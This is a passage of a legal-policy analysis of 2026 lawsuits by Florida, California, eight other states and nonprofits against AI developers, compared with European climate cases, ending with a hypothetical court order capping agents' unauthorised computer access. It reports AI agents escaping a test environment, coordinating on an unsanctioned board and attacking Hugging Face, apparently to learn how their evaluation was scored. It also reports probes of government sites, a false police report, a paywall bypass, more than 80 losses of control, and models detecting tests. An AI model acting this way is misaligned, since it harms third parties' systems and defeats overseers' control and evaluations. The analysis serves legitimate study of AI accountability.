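| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair competition |
| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

The plaintiffs all filed in state courts. None relies on a constitutional right, and none appears to have asked for a numerical safety threshold.

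### Florida's suit before and after the Hugging Face attack

Florida sued first, in the circuit court of Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors addicted, while OpenAI marketed it as safe for teenagers. The state wants the court to declare the sale and marketing of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, which in American law means an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It also wants orders that stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

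Florida seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. By its count, the state has millions of ChatGPT users. A million violations would cost OpenAI up to $10 billion, so the penalties may worry the company more than the court orders.

In a product-liability claim, Florida argues that a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that by the defendants' own account the dangers of ChatGPT include human extinction. But Florida seeks only damages on that claim, and a court cannot award damages for an extinction that has not happened.

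An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* said the company had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective mode and parental controls. The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida had prepared for the move to federal court by disclaiming every federal claim. It cites the federal law on children's privacy only to show what counts as unfair under Florida law.

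In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general (2026), including Florida's, wrote to Altman that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe posed an imminent risk.

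On 28 September, Florida widened its case by asking for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, such as its use of the first person. As evidence, the state cites Hugging Face as well as an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal. The state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

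Florida's best argument relies on the industry's own statements. The state cites an open letter in which 1,300 AI employees called for enforced slowdowns if necessary, and a warning by Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, about irreversible loss of control. Florida writes that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". In Urgenda, the Dutch government admitted that warming was dangerous, so the judges did not have to resolve a dispute about the science. Florida hopes OpenAI's statements will have the same effect.

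They are good evidence of danger but weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a company can, without contradicting itself, want a limit on the whole industry and deny that it is breaking the law in the meantime.

OpenAI had already stopped training its latest models when Florida filed its motion, so the motion cannot have caused the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause on 26 September, two days before the filing. The company had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. It had also paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

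In September OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Florida wants almost the same condition but would also require an outsider to be confident. OpenAI could argue that its own pause makes an order unnecessary, much as Shell successfully cited its own emissions target. American judges tend to distrust this defence because a company that stops voluntarily can start again, as OpenAI had announced it would.

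The scope of the motion is a bigger problem for Florida. In June the state asked for orders about OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida" and did not request a halt to new models. A temporary injunction normally protects the claimant's position until the court decides the claims in the complaint. OpenAI can therefore object that Florida is asking for more in the interim than it would get by winning. Florida would presumably reply that, in its nuisance claim, it does ask the court to halt the threat of future harm. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists no ruling on the motion.

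### Eight more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Six of the eight had signed the August letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those that state attorneys general had recently settled with Meta over its social media products.

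Most of these states' allegations concern ChatGPT's behaviour towards its users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that people trust it and keep talking. They allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would cooperate with states on industry-wide rules.

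Some of the states also want limits on the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. There is no accepted test for alignment, partly because models may detect when they are being tested. A judge who granted the request as written would therefore impose a ban with no foreseeable end. The judge would also have to define "self-improving", because developers already use their models to help build the next ones.

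### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November, four groups sued AI developers in the Superior Court in San Francisco. They ask for an injunction and no money. Public Citizen, one of the four, says in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) that the suit aims to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the goal as a freeze.

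These lawsuits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a claimant can rely on a breach of another law, such as one against computer intrusion, and ask for an order to stop it. The Dutch courts similarly used treaties to interpret the duty of care, but those treaties did not bind the defendant in their own right, whereas the statute a claimant relies on in California does.

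The alleged facts fall into two groups, the first of which is incidents. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, lists the Hugging Face incident, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, access to the Australian health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall around vote data in Georgia. It attributes the last two to Anthropic's models.

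The second group consists of the developers' statements about themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The company also told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies risk liability if they hide a serious risk from investors, so such a disclosure is harder to disown than a remark in an interview. But a judge would know that companies also list remote risks to protect themselves.

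Suing five developers together weakens the substitution defence but makes the case harder to prove. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against OpenAI but not against Meta. The claimants need either separate proof against each company or a general finding that nobody can currently develop such models safely. They argue for the general finding by saying that the developers have no reliable method of controlling their systems.

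A separate lawsuit makes the opposite complaint, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so developers that want to slow down together have a legal reason to be cautious. An injunction in the nonprofits' case would avoid this problem by binding all five companies without any agreement between them.

### California's case about unsafe testing

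Four days later, California sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court. According to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. The case concerns how OpenAI tests models before release, so the state does not need to prove that ChatGPT harmed a customer.

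The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives this account of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI knew that its experimental models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. It removed or left out the protections it builds into public models, and tested the experimental ones in a flawed environment. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face.

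If California proves all this, it has a strong case that OpenAI was careless in the ordinary sense. The Dutch cellar-hatch test considers how burdensome a precaution would have been, and a company of OpenAI's size could have sealed its test environment better with little trouble.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody can turn that into a failure rate without the number of test runs. The term "loss of control" is also vague. The nonprofits mention reports of thousands of events under investigation across several companies, and Stan cites an Axios report of tens of thousands at OpenAI and Anthropic alone. These figures almost certainly refer to different kinds of events.

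California does not need a rate, however, because a court deciding whether to issue an injunction considers whether the harm is likely to happen again, and 80 earlier failures are good evidence that it is. Milieudefensie lost part of its case against Shell for lack of such evidence. OpenAI will probably reply that most of the 80 failures were harmless and that it has since fixed the causes. California says the company has refused to hand over details of all the incidents, so the suit's first useful result may be the disclosure of OpenAI's records.

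Neither November suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

### Why the claimants avoid the Constitution

The climate claimants in Europe relied on rights that oblige a state to protect people. The US Constitution contains hardly any such rights. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a Wisconsin county had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, but left the boy with him. When the boy was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated the boy's rights. It read the Due Process Clause as a limit on what a state may do to people, not as a guarantee of "certain minimal levels of safety and security".

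The county had been warned, as the Turkish authorities had been about the rubbish tip, but in Wisconsin the warnings made no difference.

Lower courts recognise two main exceptions. A state must protect people it holds in custody, and in most of the country it is liable if its own officials create or increase a danger. Someone suing over AI might use the second exception if, for example, a government agency had made a developer remove a safeguard, but a failure to regulate would not be enough. The Constitution also binds only public authorities, with rare exceptions, so it provides no claim against OpenAI.

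In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015, arguing that the Constitution's guarantee of due process includes a right to a climate system that can sustain human life. They asked the court to order a plan for phasing out fossil fuel emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

To sue in a federal court, claimants must have standing: a concrete injury, a defendant whose conduct caused it, and a remedy that a court can give. In January 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that the claimants had shown an injury and found enough evidence of causation to go to trial, but ruled against them on the remedy by two votes to one. The majority doubted that the plan the claimants wanted would stop the harm. It held that in any event no federal court could order, design or supervise such a plan, because doing so would involve countless policy decisions that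 belong to Congress and the president. The dissenting judge replied that slowing the damage would itself be a remedy.

The Dutch Supreme Court had rejected both objections in Urgenda the month before. The American majority, by contrast, expected a court would have to oversee the plan for decades, and thought judges had no standard for deciding whether it was good enough. The claimants later asked only for a declaration of their rights, but the appeals court ended the case in 2024 and the US Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

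Some state constitutions go further. Montana's guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", and in December 2024 the state's supreme court relied on it to strike down a law that kept officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. The claim succeeded because the constitution states the right explicitly. An AI claimant would need a state constitution that protects people from dangerous technology as explicitly, or a judge willing to stretch a general right to safety to cover AI.

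### What consumer law and public nuisance offer instead

The statutes in these suits expressly allow attorneys general to seek injunctions on behalf of the public, so they do not have to find a victim with standing or persuade a judge to recognise a new right. The statutes also place the duty directly on the company, so courts do not have to extend it from the state to private parties, as the Dutch courts did with Shell.

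Another advantage of a deception claim is that the judge does not have to decide how safe an AI model should be. California alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. If the court finds from the company's records that nobody was overseeing the experiments, the promise was misleading, whatever level of risk the law would tolerate. But the company can comply with an order against deception by dropping the promise. The slogan of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is "Stop calling it safe". A developer could meet that demand by adding a warning label while training the same models in the same way.

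Public nuisance is better suited to prevention, since the remedy is to end the dangerous condition. It is also the area of American law in which a court has come closest to imposing an Urgenda-style order on a company. In 1907, the US Supreme Court sided with Georgia, which had complained that sulphur fumes from two copper smelters across the border in Tennessee were killing its forests and crops. In 1915, when one smelter had still not done enough to reduce its fumes, the court limited it to 20 tons of sulphur a day during the growing season and 40 tons a day for the rest of the year, and had a scientist inspect the plant. The justices set these limits even though they admitted that the evidence did not show exactly how much sulphur Georgia could tolerate.

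A modern attempt to have courts limit carbon dioxide emissions failed. In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large power companies for public nuisance, and asked the court to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. This was a reduction pathway, a series of dated numerical limits, much like the one the German court later required parliament to draw up. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). The justices held that judges could not set such limits under federal nuisance law because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. They added that an expert agency was better equipped to do it.

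Plaintiffs suing AI developers can distinguish that case, because Congress has not given any agency comparable power over frontier models. The remark about expertise is harder to answer. Engineers could weigh the sulphur that came out of the smelter's chimney, but a judge who wanted to limit losses of control would first have to define what counts as one.

State courts also disagree about how far public nuisance extends. Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the making, marketing and selling of a lawful product. That reasoning would weaken Florida's nuisance claim, which is about the sale and marketing of ChatGPT. California's courts have applied nuisance law more broadly, holding paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous,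 even though it was legal at the time.

California's claim against OpenAI is safer still, because it challenges an activity rather than a product. The state's difficulty is showing that a public right is at stake, since Hugging Face is a private company and a break-in at one company is normally a private wrong. The state argues that any product or service relying on an internet connection could be next. A sceptical judge may answer that courts want to see a probable harm, not just a possible one, before they stop an activity. The state's obvious reply would be that there have been more than 80 losses of control.

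### How the requests compare with the climate orders

In the most ambitious American requests, Florida seeks a ban on new models until a third party approves the safeguards, some of the eight states seek limits that last until OpenAI proves alignment, and the nonprofits seek a freeze. None of these is a result order like the one Urgenda obtained, or a target-setting order like the one the German complainants obtained.

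A claimant who makes such a request does not have to find a number, the step at which Milieudefensie failed. The request also reverses the burden of proof. Urgenda had to show that anything less than a 25% cut was too little, whereas under the order Florida seeks, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

But someone still has to decide what is good enough. Florida would leave that to a third party, who would face the same measurement difficulties as a judge. The Dutch order also restricted the defendant much less. It let the government choose among thousands of ways to cut emissions, and the economy carried on in the meantime. A ban on new models would stop the company's main activity, so a judge would want stronger evidence before granting it.

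The requests about children resemble orders in ordinary consumer cases and are much more likely to succeed. A judge can check whether a company obtained parental consent. If these cases settle, as the states' dispute with Meta did, the terms could include safety figures that no court could have derived, because the parties can agree on any number.

### The defences

The states should have little trouble establishing standing. The constitutional test that the Juliana plaintiffs failed applies only in federal courts, which is one reason the return of Florida's case to a state court mattered. The nonprofits face a harder test, because since 2004 a private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time and other resources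 to counter a threat to its existing mission, as long as it did not use them on the lawsuit. A group that already worked on AI safety could probably show this. The developers will argue that such a group diverted nothing, because campaigning against AI is its normal work.

OpenAI can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The argument has already come up in a private suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow told a federal court that the amendment could not shield the company's conduct. Nobody knows yet how far the protection reaches. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

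The free-speech defence is strongest where an order would control what ChatGPT tells people, as Florida's request about first-person language would. Keeping all minors off the service would also restrict what they may read, and the Supreme Court has held that minors have free-speech rights. The defence looks weak against California, because breaking into a computer is not speech and an order to seal a test environment would not prevent OpenAI from expressing anything. A ban on training new models falls in between, since a developer could compare it to forbidding a publisher to print.

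Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The federal judge who returned Florida's case to state court decided only that "complete" pre-emption, the rare kind that turns a state claim into a federal one, did not apply. OpenAI can still argue in the state court that a specific federal rule conflicts with one of Florida's claims. It would have more federal law to cite if Congress had passed a general law on AI safety. President Trump's remark to journalists in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", reported by Condon, does not override state law.

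A related objection applies mainly to Florida. OpenAI develops its models in California and sells them worldwide, so a Florida county judge would be deciding what an out-of-state company may build for everyone. The Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in another, although the Supreme Court has recently read that limit narrowly. OpenAI would ask the judge to confine any order to ChatGPT's operation in Florida, and the state asked for little more in its June complaint. California does not have this problem, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

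The most serious defence to the broad requests is probably that courts have no standard for deciding them. American courts refuse to decide some questions because the law gives them no workable test. In 2019 the US Supreme Court refused to rule on partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, because it found no neutral way to say how much was too much. The majority in Juliana relied on that decision. State courts are free to take another view, but they face the same practical problem. If an auditor hired by OpenAI approved its safeguards and Florida objected to the auditor, the judge would have to decide what a competent approval involves.

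Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. The phrase "No new models without third-party approved safety guardrails" does not specify what counts as a new model, who may approve the guardrails or which risks they have to cover. OpenAI could argue that it would not know how to obey, and a judge who agreed would have to either refuse the request or write a more precise order.

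## How an order to an AI developer could be framed

Governments that lost climate cases complained that the judges had made policy, which is parliament's job. An AI developer would make much the same complaint. Courts have answered it mainly by how they word their orders. A judge can set a result the defendant must achieve, make the defendant set its own target, require a risk assessment before the defendant acts, or order the defendant to stop an activity.

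### Whether the judges were making policy

In Urgenda, the Dutch state invoked the rule that a Dutch court may not order parliament to legislate. It also argued, more broadly, that decisions about emissions involve political trade-offs that a court should not make.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands gave two reasons why courts may not order legislation. First, courts should stay out of the political decision whether to pass a particular law. Second, a civil judgment binds only the parties, but a judge who dictated a statute's content would indirectly bind people who took no part in the case. Neither reason applied to the 25% order, because parliament would still decide what any new laws said.

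The judges replied to the broad objection that government and parliament decide on emissions within the limits of the law, including the European Convention on Human Rights. They also called the situation exceptional, because the state itself agreed that the danger was grave and that the country urgently needed to act. They had ordered only a minimum reduction and let the state choose how to achieve it.

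That freedom was limited in practice, because few measures could cut a country's emissions within the year that remained. But the order had applied since 2015, so the state was responsible for most of the delay.

Germany's Constitutional Court had a firmer legal basis, because the constitution expressly gives it the power to review statutes. It found the provisions of the Climate Change Act incompatible with the constitution and gave parliament a deadline to correct them. Declaring them void would have removed the 2030 target and the annual limits, leaving the complainants worse off.

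The German court had used the same form of order in February 2010, when it held that parliament had not calculated basic unemployment benefits by a sound and transparent method. The judges did not find the payments obviously too low and refused to name a better amount, but they gave parliament until the end of the year to recalculate them. A German court that found a gap in AI law would probably also check the method and the timetable and leave the number to parliament.

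Critics of the climate rulings can draw on *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller compared some disputes, such as those over setting wages and prices, to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. A court hears two parties argue about one strand and cannot see how its decision affects the rest. A national emissions target is that kind of problem because it affects farmers, power stations, drivers and the public budget, and most of the people affected are not in court.

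The Dutch legal scholar Laura Burgers offers one of the best defences in *Should Judges Make Climate Change Law?* (2020). She argues that people increasingly regard a healthy environment as a constitutional matter and a precondition for democracy. On that view, judges who protect it are playing the same role as when they protect free speech or the right to vote.

Fuller's argument is convincing against a court that tries to find the best target. It is weaker against a court that enforces a minimum, because the judge leaves most of the interdependent choices open, although meeting even a minimum takes money and effort from other purposes. Burgers's defence depends on broad agreement that the interest at stake is fundamental. That agreement exists for the climate in much of Europe, but not yet for catastrophic AI risk.

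Winning can also do political harm. Bookman, Doyle and colleagues warn in *Let the courts decide?*, a report on climate litigation and democracy, that relying too heavily on judges risks a backlash, and that people may lose faith in democracy if governments ignore the rulings. Some of this has already happened in the Netherlands. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) describes a widespread view among right-wing politicians that civil courts are overstepping their mandate, and attempts in parliament to make it harder for interest groups to sue the state.

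Dutch courts do not order legislation because doing so would instruct parliament and bind people who are not parties to the case. An order against a company does neither, and courts routinely order companies to change how they operate. A company could raise the objection only where lawmakers have already regulated the same conduct, as Shell argued about emissions and as AI developers would argue about the EU's AI Act. The objection would apply fully to a suit against a government for failing to regulate AI.

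### An order to reach a number

A Belgian case shows that judges can still issue a numerical order after Urgenda, and that they disagree about whether they should. The campaign group Klimaatzaak ("climate case") and tens of thousands of citizens sued the federal government and Belgium's three regions. In 2021 a Brussels court found that all four had been negligent and violated human rights, but it refused to order a percentage cut in emissions because of the separation of powers.

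On 30 November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal went further and ordered the federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region to do their part in cutting Belgian emissions to at least 55% below the 1990 level by 2030. It found no fault with Wallonia. The claimants had wanted a deeper cut, but the EU had adopted 55% as its union-wide target, so the court could treat it as a minimum with both scientific and political support.

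Claimants in climate cases typically ask the court to measure the government against goals that somebody else has set. Rodríguez-Garavito (2025), in *Climate Change on Trial*, studied 467 climate cases based on human rights and found that most build on the Paris Agreement and the reports of the UN's climate panel.

The Belgian order does not say how much of the national cut each authority owes. If Belgium reached only 50%, the federal government, Flanders and Wallonia could each blame the others. An order telling three AI developers to reduce their combined number of break-ins would have the same flaw, so each developer needs its own target.

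To impose such an order, a court would need a quantity that the developer controls, records of its current level, and a numerical target set outside the litigation. The most realistic source for the target is a promise in the developer's own safety framework, so the judge would not have to choose one. A target that the claimant's expert calculated for the trial would be much easier to attack on appeal, as Milieudefensie found when it recalculated the necessary cuts for oil and gas.

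A result order against a state would be harder to justify for AI than it was for emissions. The Dutch government could regulate nearly every source of Dutch emissions, and it already published the total. No government compiles a national count of AI failures, and in the EU the European Commission supervises the developers of the most capable models. A Dutch judge who ordered the government to halve the failures of those models would be holding it responsible for something largely outside its control.

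Orders that require a numerical result usually fail because an appeal court rejects the number, as in the Shell case. They can also fail if the defendant reaches the number without reducing the danger, for example by adding harmless tasks to the count.

### An order to set a target

In a case about Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island with low-lying coasts, Greenpeace sued the Netherlands over its climate policy. It asked for specific results, including net zero emissions from Dutch territory by 2040. On 28 January 2026, The Hague District Court (2026) found the policy unlawful but did not order the specific results Greenpeace had requested.

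The court instead gave the state 18 months, until late July 2027, to write new emissions targets into national law. The targets must be absolute and cover the whole economy, with interim steps up to 2050 (Clifford Chance, *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights*, 2026). The state must also disclose how much the country can still emit and, by 2030, adopt and carry out a plan to protect Bonaire from climate change.

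The Bonaire order is more intrusive than the one in Urgenda in one respect. The judges required the targets to be in the law, whereas the Supreme Court in Urgenda left parliament free to decide whether to legislate at all. The Bonaire judges considered their requirement permissible because, according to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026), Dutch courts are barred only from ordering specific legislation in detail. The climate minister, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026), told parliament that the state decided in April to appeal, but the government acknowledges that the order applies in the meantime.

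The judges managed to reject the existing targets without saying what the right ones would be. They looked at the state's reasons and counted each missing one against it:

- The state could not show that its targets met the UN's minimum for developed countries.
- It had not explained why Dutch emissions per person could fairly exceed the global average budget per person.
- It had taken past emissions as the starting point, which favours countries that polluted heavily.
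- It had no interim targets between 2030 and 2050, and would probably miss the target for 2030.
- It had not put a clear figure on what the country could still emit, and its targets left out aviation and shipping.

Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt point out in their Verfassungsblog article that scientific uncertainty about the correct percentage therefore hardly mattered, although it had defeated much of the case against Shell. They are less satisfied with how the judges treated the decisions of UN climate conferences, because the court seemed to regard some of them as binding without explaining why.

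A claimant suing an AI developer could similarly ask whether the developer's limit covers its internal tests or only the products it sells, whether the company simply took last year's failure rate as its starting point, and whether there are any steps between today and the final date. A judge can ask these questions without knowing what failure rate would be safe. An order might then give the developer six months to publish a numerical limit on unauthorised access by its agents, with interim steps and reasons. The claimant would have to prove only that the current limit is missing or unexplained, which is far easier than proving what the number should be.

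The developer could pick a weak target. De Jong and van Asselt doubt that even the Bonaire judgment gives enough guidance on what a fair target would be. In a dispute over compliance, a court can find the new Dutch targets too weak, but it cannot impose its own figure, because the Bonaire judges dismissed that part of Greenpeace's claim. The problem would be worse in AI, because no law contains a goal like the Paris Agreement's against which a court could test the developer's choice.

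Careful drafting could help a little. The order could forbid any limit looser than the developer's current performance. A judge can easily justify that because the company has already shown it can perform that well. The order could also require the developer to explain any limit looser than its competitors'. That would lead to arguments about whether the products are comparable, but the developer would have to produce evidence.

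This form of order has a clear precedent against a state in the Netherlands and Germany. The difficulty is finding something that a national government is free to regulate. A government could set limits for the AI agents that its own tax offices, hospitals and police use. But it could not easily set them for the training of frontier models, and a Dutch civil court cannot give orders to the European Commission.

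### An order to assess the risk first

Norway's energy ministry approved three oil and gas developments in the North Sea, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, based on studies that covered emissions from producing the oil and gas but not from burning them. Greenpeace and a Norwegian youth group sued in 2023. On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court held the approvals invalid.

The Supreme Court of Norway's summary of its ruling, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), sets out what the authorities must study. All eleven judges agreed that an EU directive on environmental assessments, which applies in Norway, covers emissions from burning the fuel and their expected effect on global warming. They also agreed that the authorities must consider whether a project is compatible with Norway's climate obligations. The claimants wanted the emissions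 compared with the remaining carbon budget too, but none of the judges thought the law required it.

The court decided the case on a narrower point. After the original approvals, the ministry had examined the emissions from burning the fuel and decided not to withdraw its permission. Five judges thought this had corrected the mistake. The six in the majority held that the ministry also had to consider the new fields together with all the fields Norway had already approved, which it had not done.

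The ruling's immediate effect is modest. The oil companies were not parties to the case, so their permits do not lapse automatically, and the ministry has to assess the projects again. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* that two of the three areas are already producing and the third should start next year. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, judges the ruling against the directive's aim of making such decisions transparent and democratically accountable, and finds both advances and setbacks.

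An order of this kind must be tied to a specific decision, though it needs no numerical target. An oil field requires a permit, so the authorities must have the study before they grant one. Training an AI model requires no permit. The nearest equivalent is the release of a model in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and reduce those risks. The Commission enforces these rules, but a claimant could argue in a Dutch court that a careful company would not release a model without such an assessment, whatever the Commission does.

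The Norwegian majority's reasoning about combined emissions could help that claimant. Developers often assess how much risk a new model adds to what is already available. If every company does this, each release may look harmless because it adds little to the risk from the one before, even as the total risk grows. The majority rejected this approach for oil fields. A court that followed its reasoning could require a developer to assess its model's risk together with that of other models on the market.

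Assessment orders typically fail by turning into paperwork. The Norwegian ministry may do a better study and approve the same fields again, and *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry* (Norway's News in English, 2026) concludes that the government will only have to make sure new fields fit its emissions policy. AI developers already publish long risk reports and then release the model. To have much effect, an order would have to name the risks to study, assign the study to somebody independent and delay the release until the study is finished.

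This is also the easiest order to obtain against a state, because the Strasbourg court already treats investigation as a state's first duty.

### An order to stop

The Norwegian claimants also asked the courts to halt the three projects while the case continued. An appeal court first held that it had no power to do so in a case about greenhouse gas emissions, because of wider considerations about society. The Supreme Court ruled this wrong in 2025, according to its summary, *The Court of Appeal’s order set aside in case regarding petroleum fields*. The appeal court then found the approvals invalid, but it did not stop oil production and gave the government six months to correct its mistakes, according to Reuters' *Norway court invalidates approvals for three offshore fields*.

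Judges who can stop a harmful activity may still hesitate to do so once workers, investors and customers depend on it. A claimant has a better chance of getting an order before the activity begins.

Courts have been bolder about software that a government uses itself. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The judges held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The claimants did not need to show an error rate, because secrecy was a large part of the problem. The government stopped using the system.

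To order an AI developer to stop an activity, a court would need a clear description of the activity, evidence that it is likely to cause harm again, and a reason why a milder order would not be enough. Requests as broad as the American ones for a halt to new models are most likely to fail on the last point, because a judge can nearly always think of a milder order.

A narrow order has better prospects. For example, a ban on hacking tests with a live internet connection needs no threshold and leaves the developer free to train and sell models. The order still has to cover mistakes like those in Anthropic's break-ins, where the evaluators had wrongly told the model that it was offline. It should therefore also require the developer to check, before every hacking test, that the model is offline.

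### A sample order, clause by clause

Suppose a Dutch court has found that a developer breached its duty of care by letting its agents break into other people's computers, and is willing to set a numerical target. The example below shows what its order would have to contain. All the figures are invented, including the baseline, and the 25% cut matches Urgenda only to make comparison easier.

1. Addressee: The order binds the company and every subsidiary it controls.
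2. Metric: The company counts each time one of its agents enters an outside computer system without the owner's permission, whether in testing, in internal use or while working for a customer. It divides the count by the number of tasks its agents carried out.
3. Baseline: The rate in the year before the judgment was 40 unauthorised accesses per million tasks.
4. Dated steps: The rate must be no higher than 35 per million six months after the judgment, and no higher than 30 after a year.
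5. Freedom of means: The company decides how to comply, for example by retraining its models, monitoring them or limiting their internet access.
6. Proof: An independent auditor with access to the complete logs measures the rate at each step, over at least ten million tasks of the same mix as in the baseline year, and reports to the court and the claimant.
7. Revision: Either side may ask the court to change the metric or the limits if the technology or the evidence changes. Until the court does so, the existing limits apply.
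8. Sanction: The company pays the claimant €1 million for each week that a report is late, and €10 million for each access per million by which it exceeds a limit.

The figures show some problems a claimant would have to solve in drafting the order. The first is that clause 4 limits a rate, whereas the order in Urgenda limited a total. If the company's agents carried out 100 million tasks in the baseline year, at 40 break-ins per million, they broke into 4,000 systems. If they carry out 300 million the next year at the permitted rate of 30 per million, they break into 9,000, and the company has complied. The Bonaire judges avoided this problem by demanding absolute targets. A cap of 3,000 break-ins would avoid it here, but at 300 million tasks it would require a rate of 10 per million, a cut of 75%. A judge would have to decide whether a fast-growing company should have to make that cut.

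Measuring each company against its own past also rewards carelessness. A developer that started at 400 per million would have to reach only 300, while one that started at 4 would have to reach 3. The Bonaire court criticized the Dutch state for using a similar starting point. If the claimant sues several developers, the order should set one ceiling for all of them, or at least credit the careful ones for what they have already done.

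Chance also affects the audit's result. Even over ten million tasks, a company whose true rate was exactly 30 would fail about half the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, it would have to aim for about 27.

A more awkward problem, which the climate cases did not raise, is that a numerical target could appear to permit illegal acts. A court can allow a country to emit a certain amount of carbon dioxide because emitting it is normally legal, but breaking into a computer is generally illegal. A judge may refuse to sign an order that seems to allow 30 break-ins per million tasks. The order would need another clause stating that it excuses no individual break-in and that the owner of each system can still sue.

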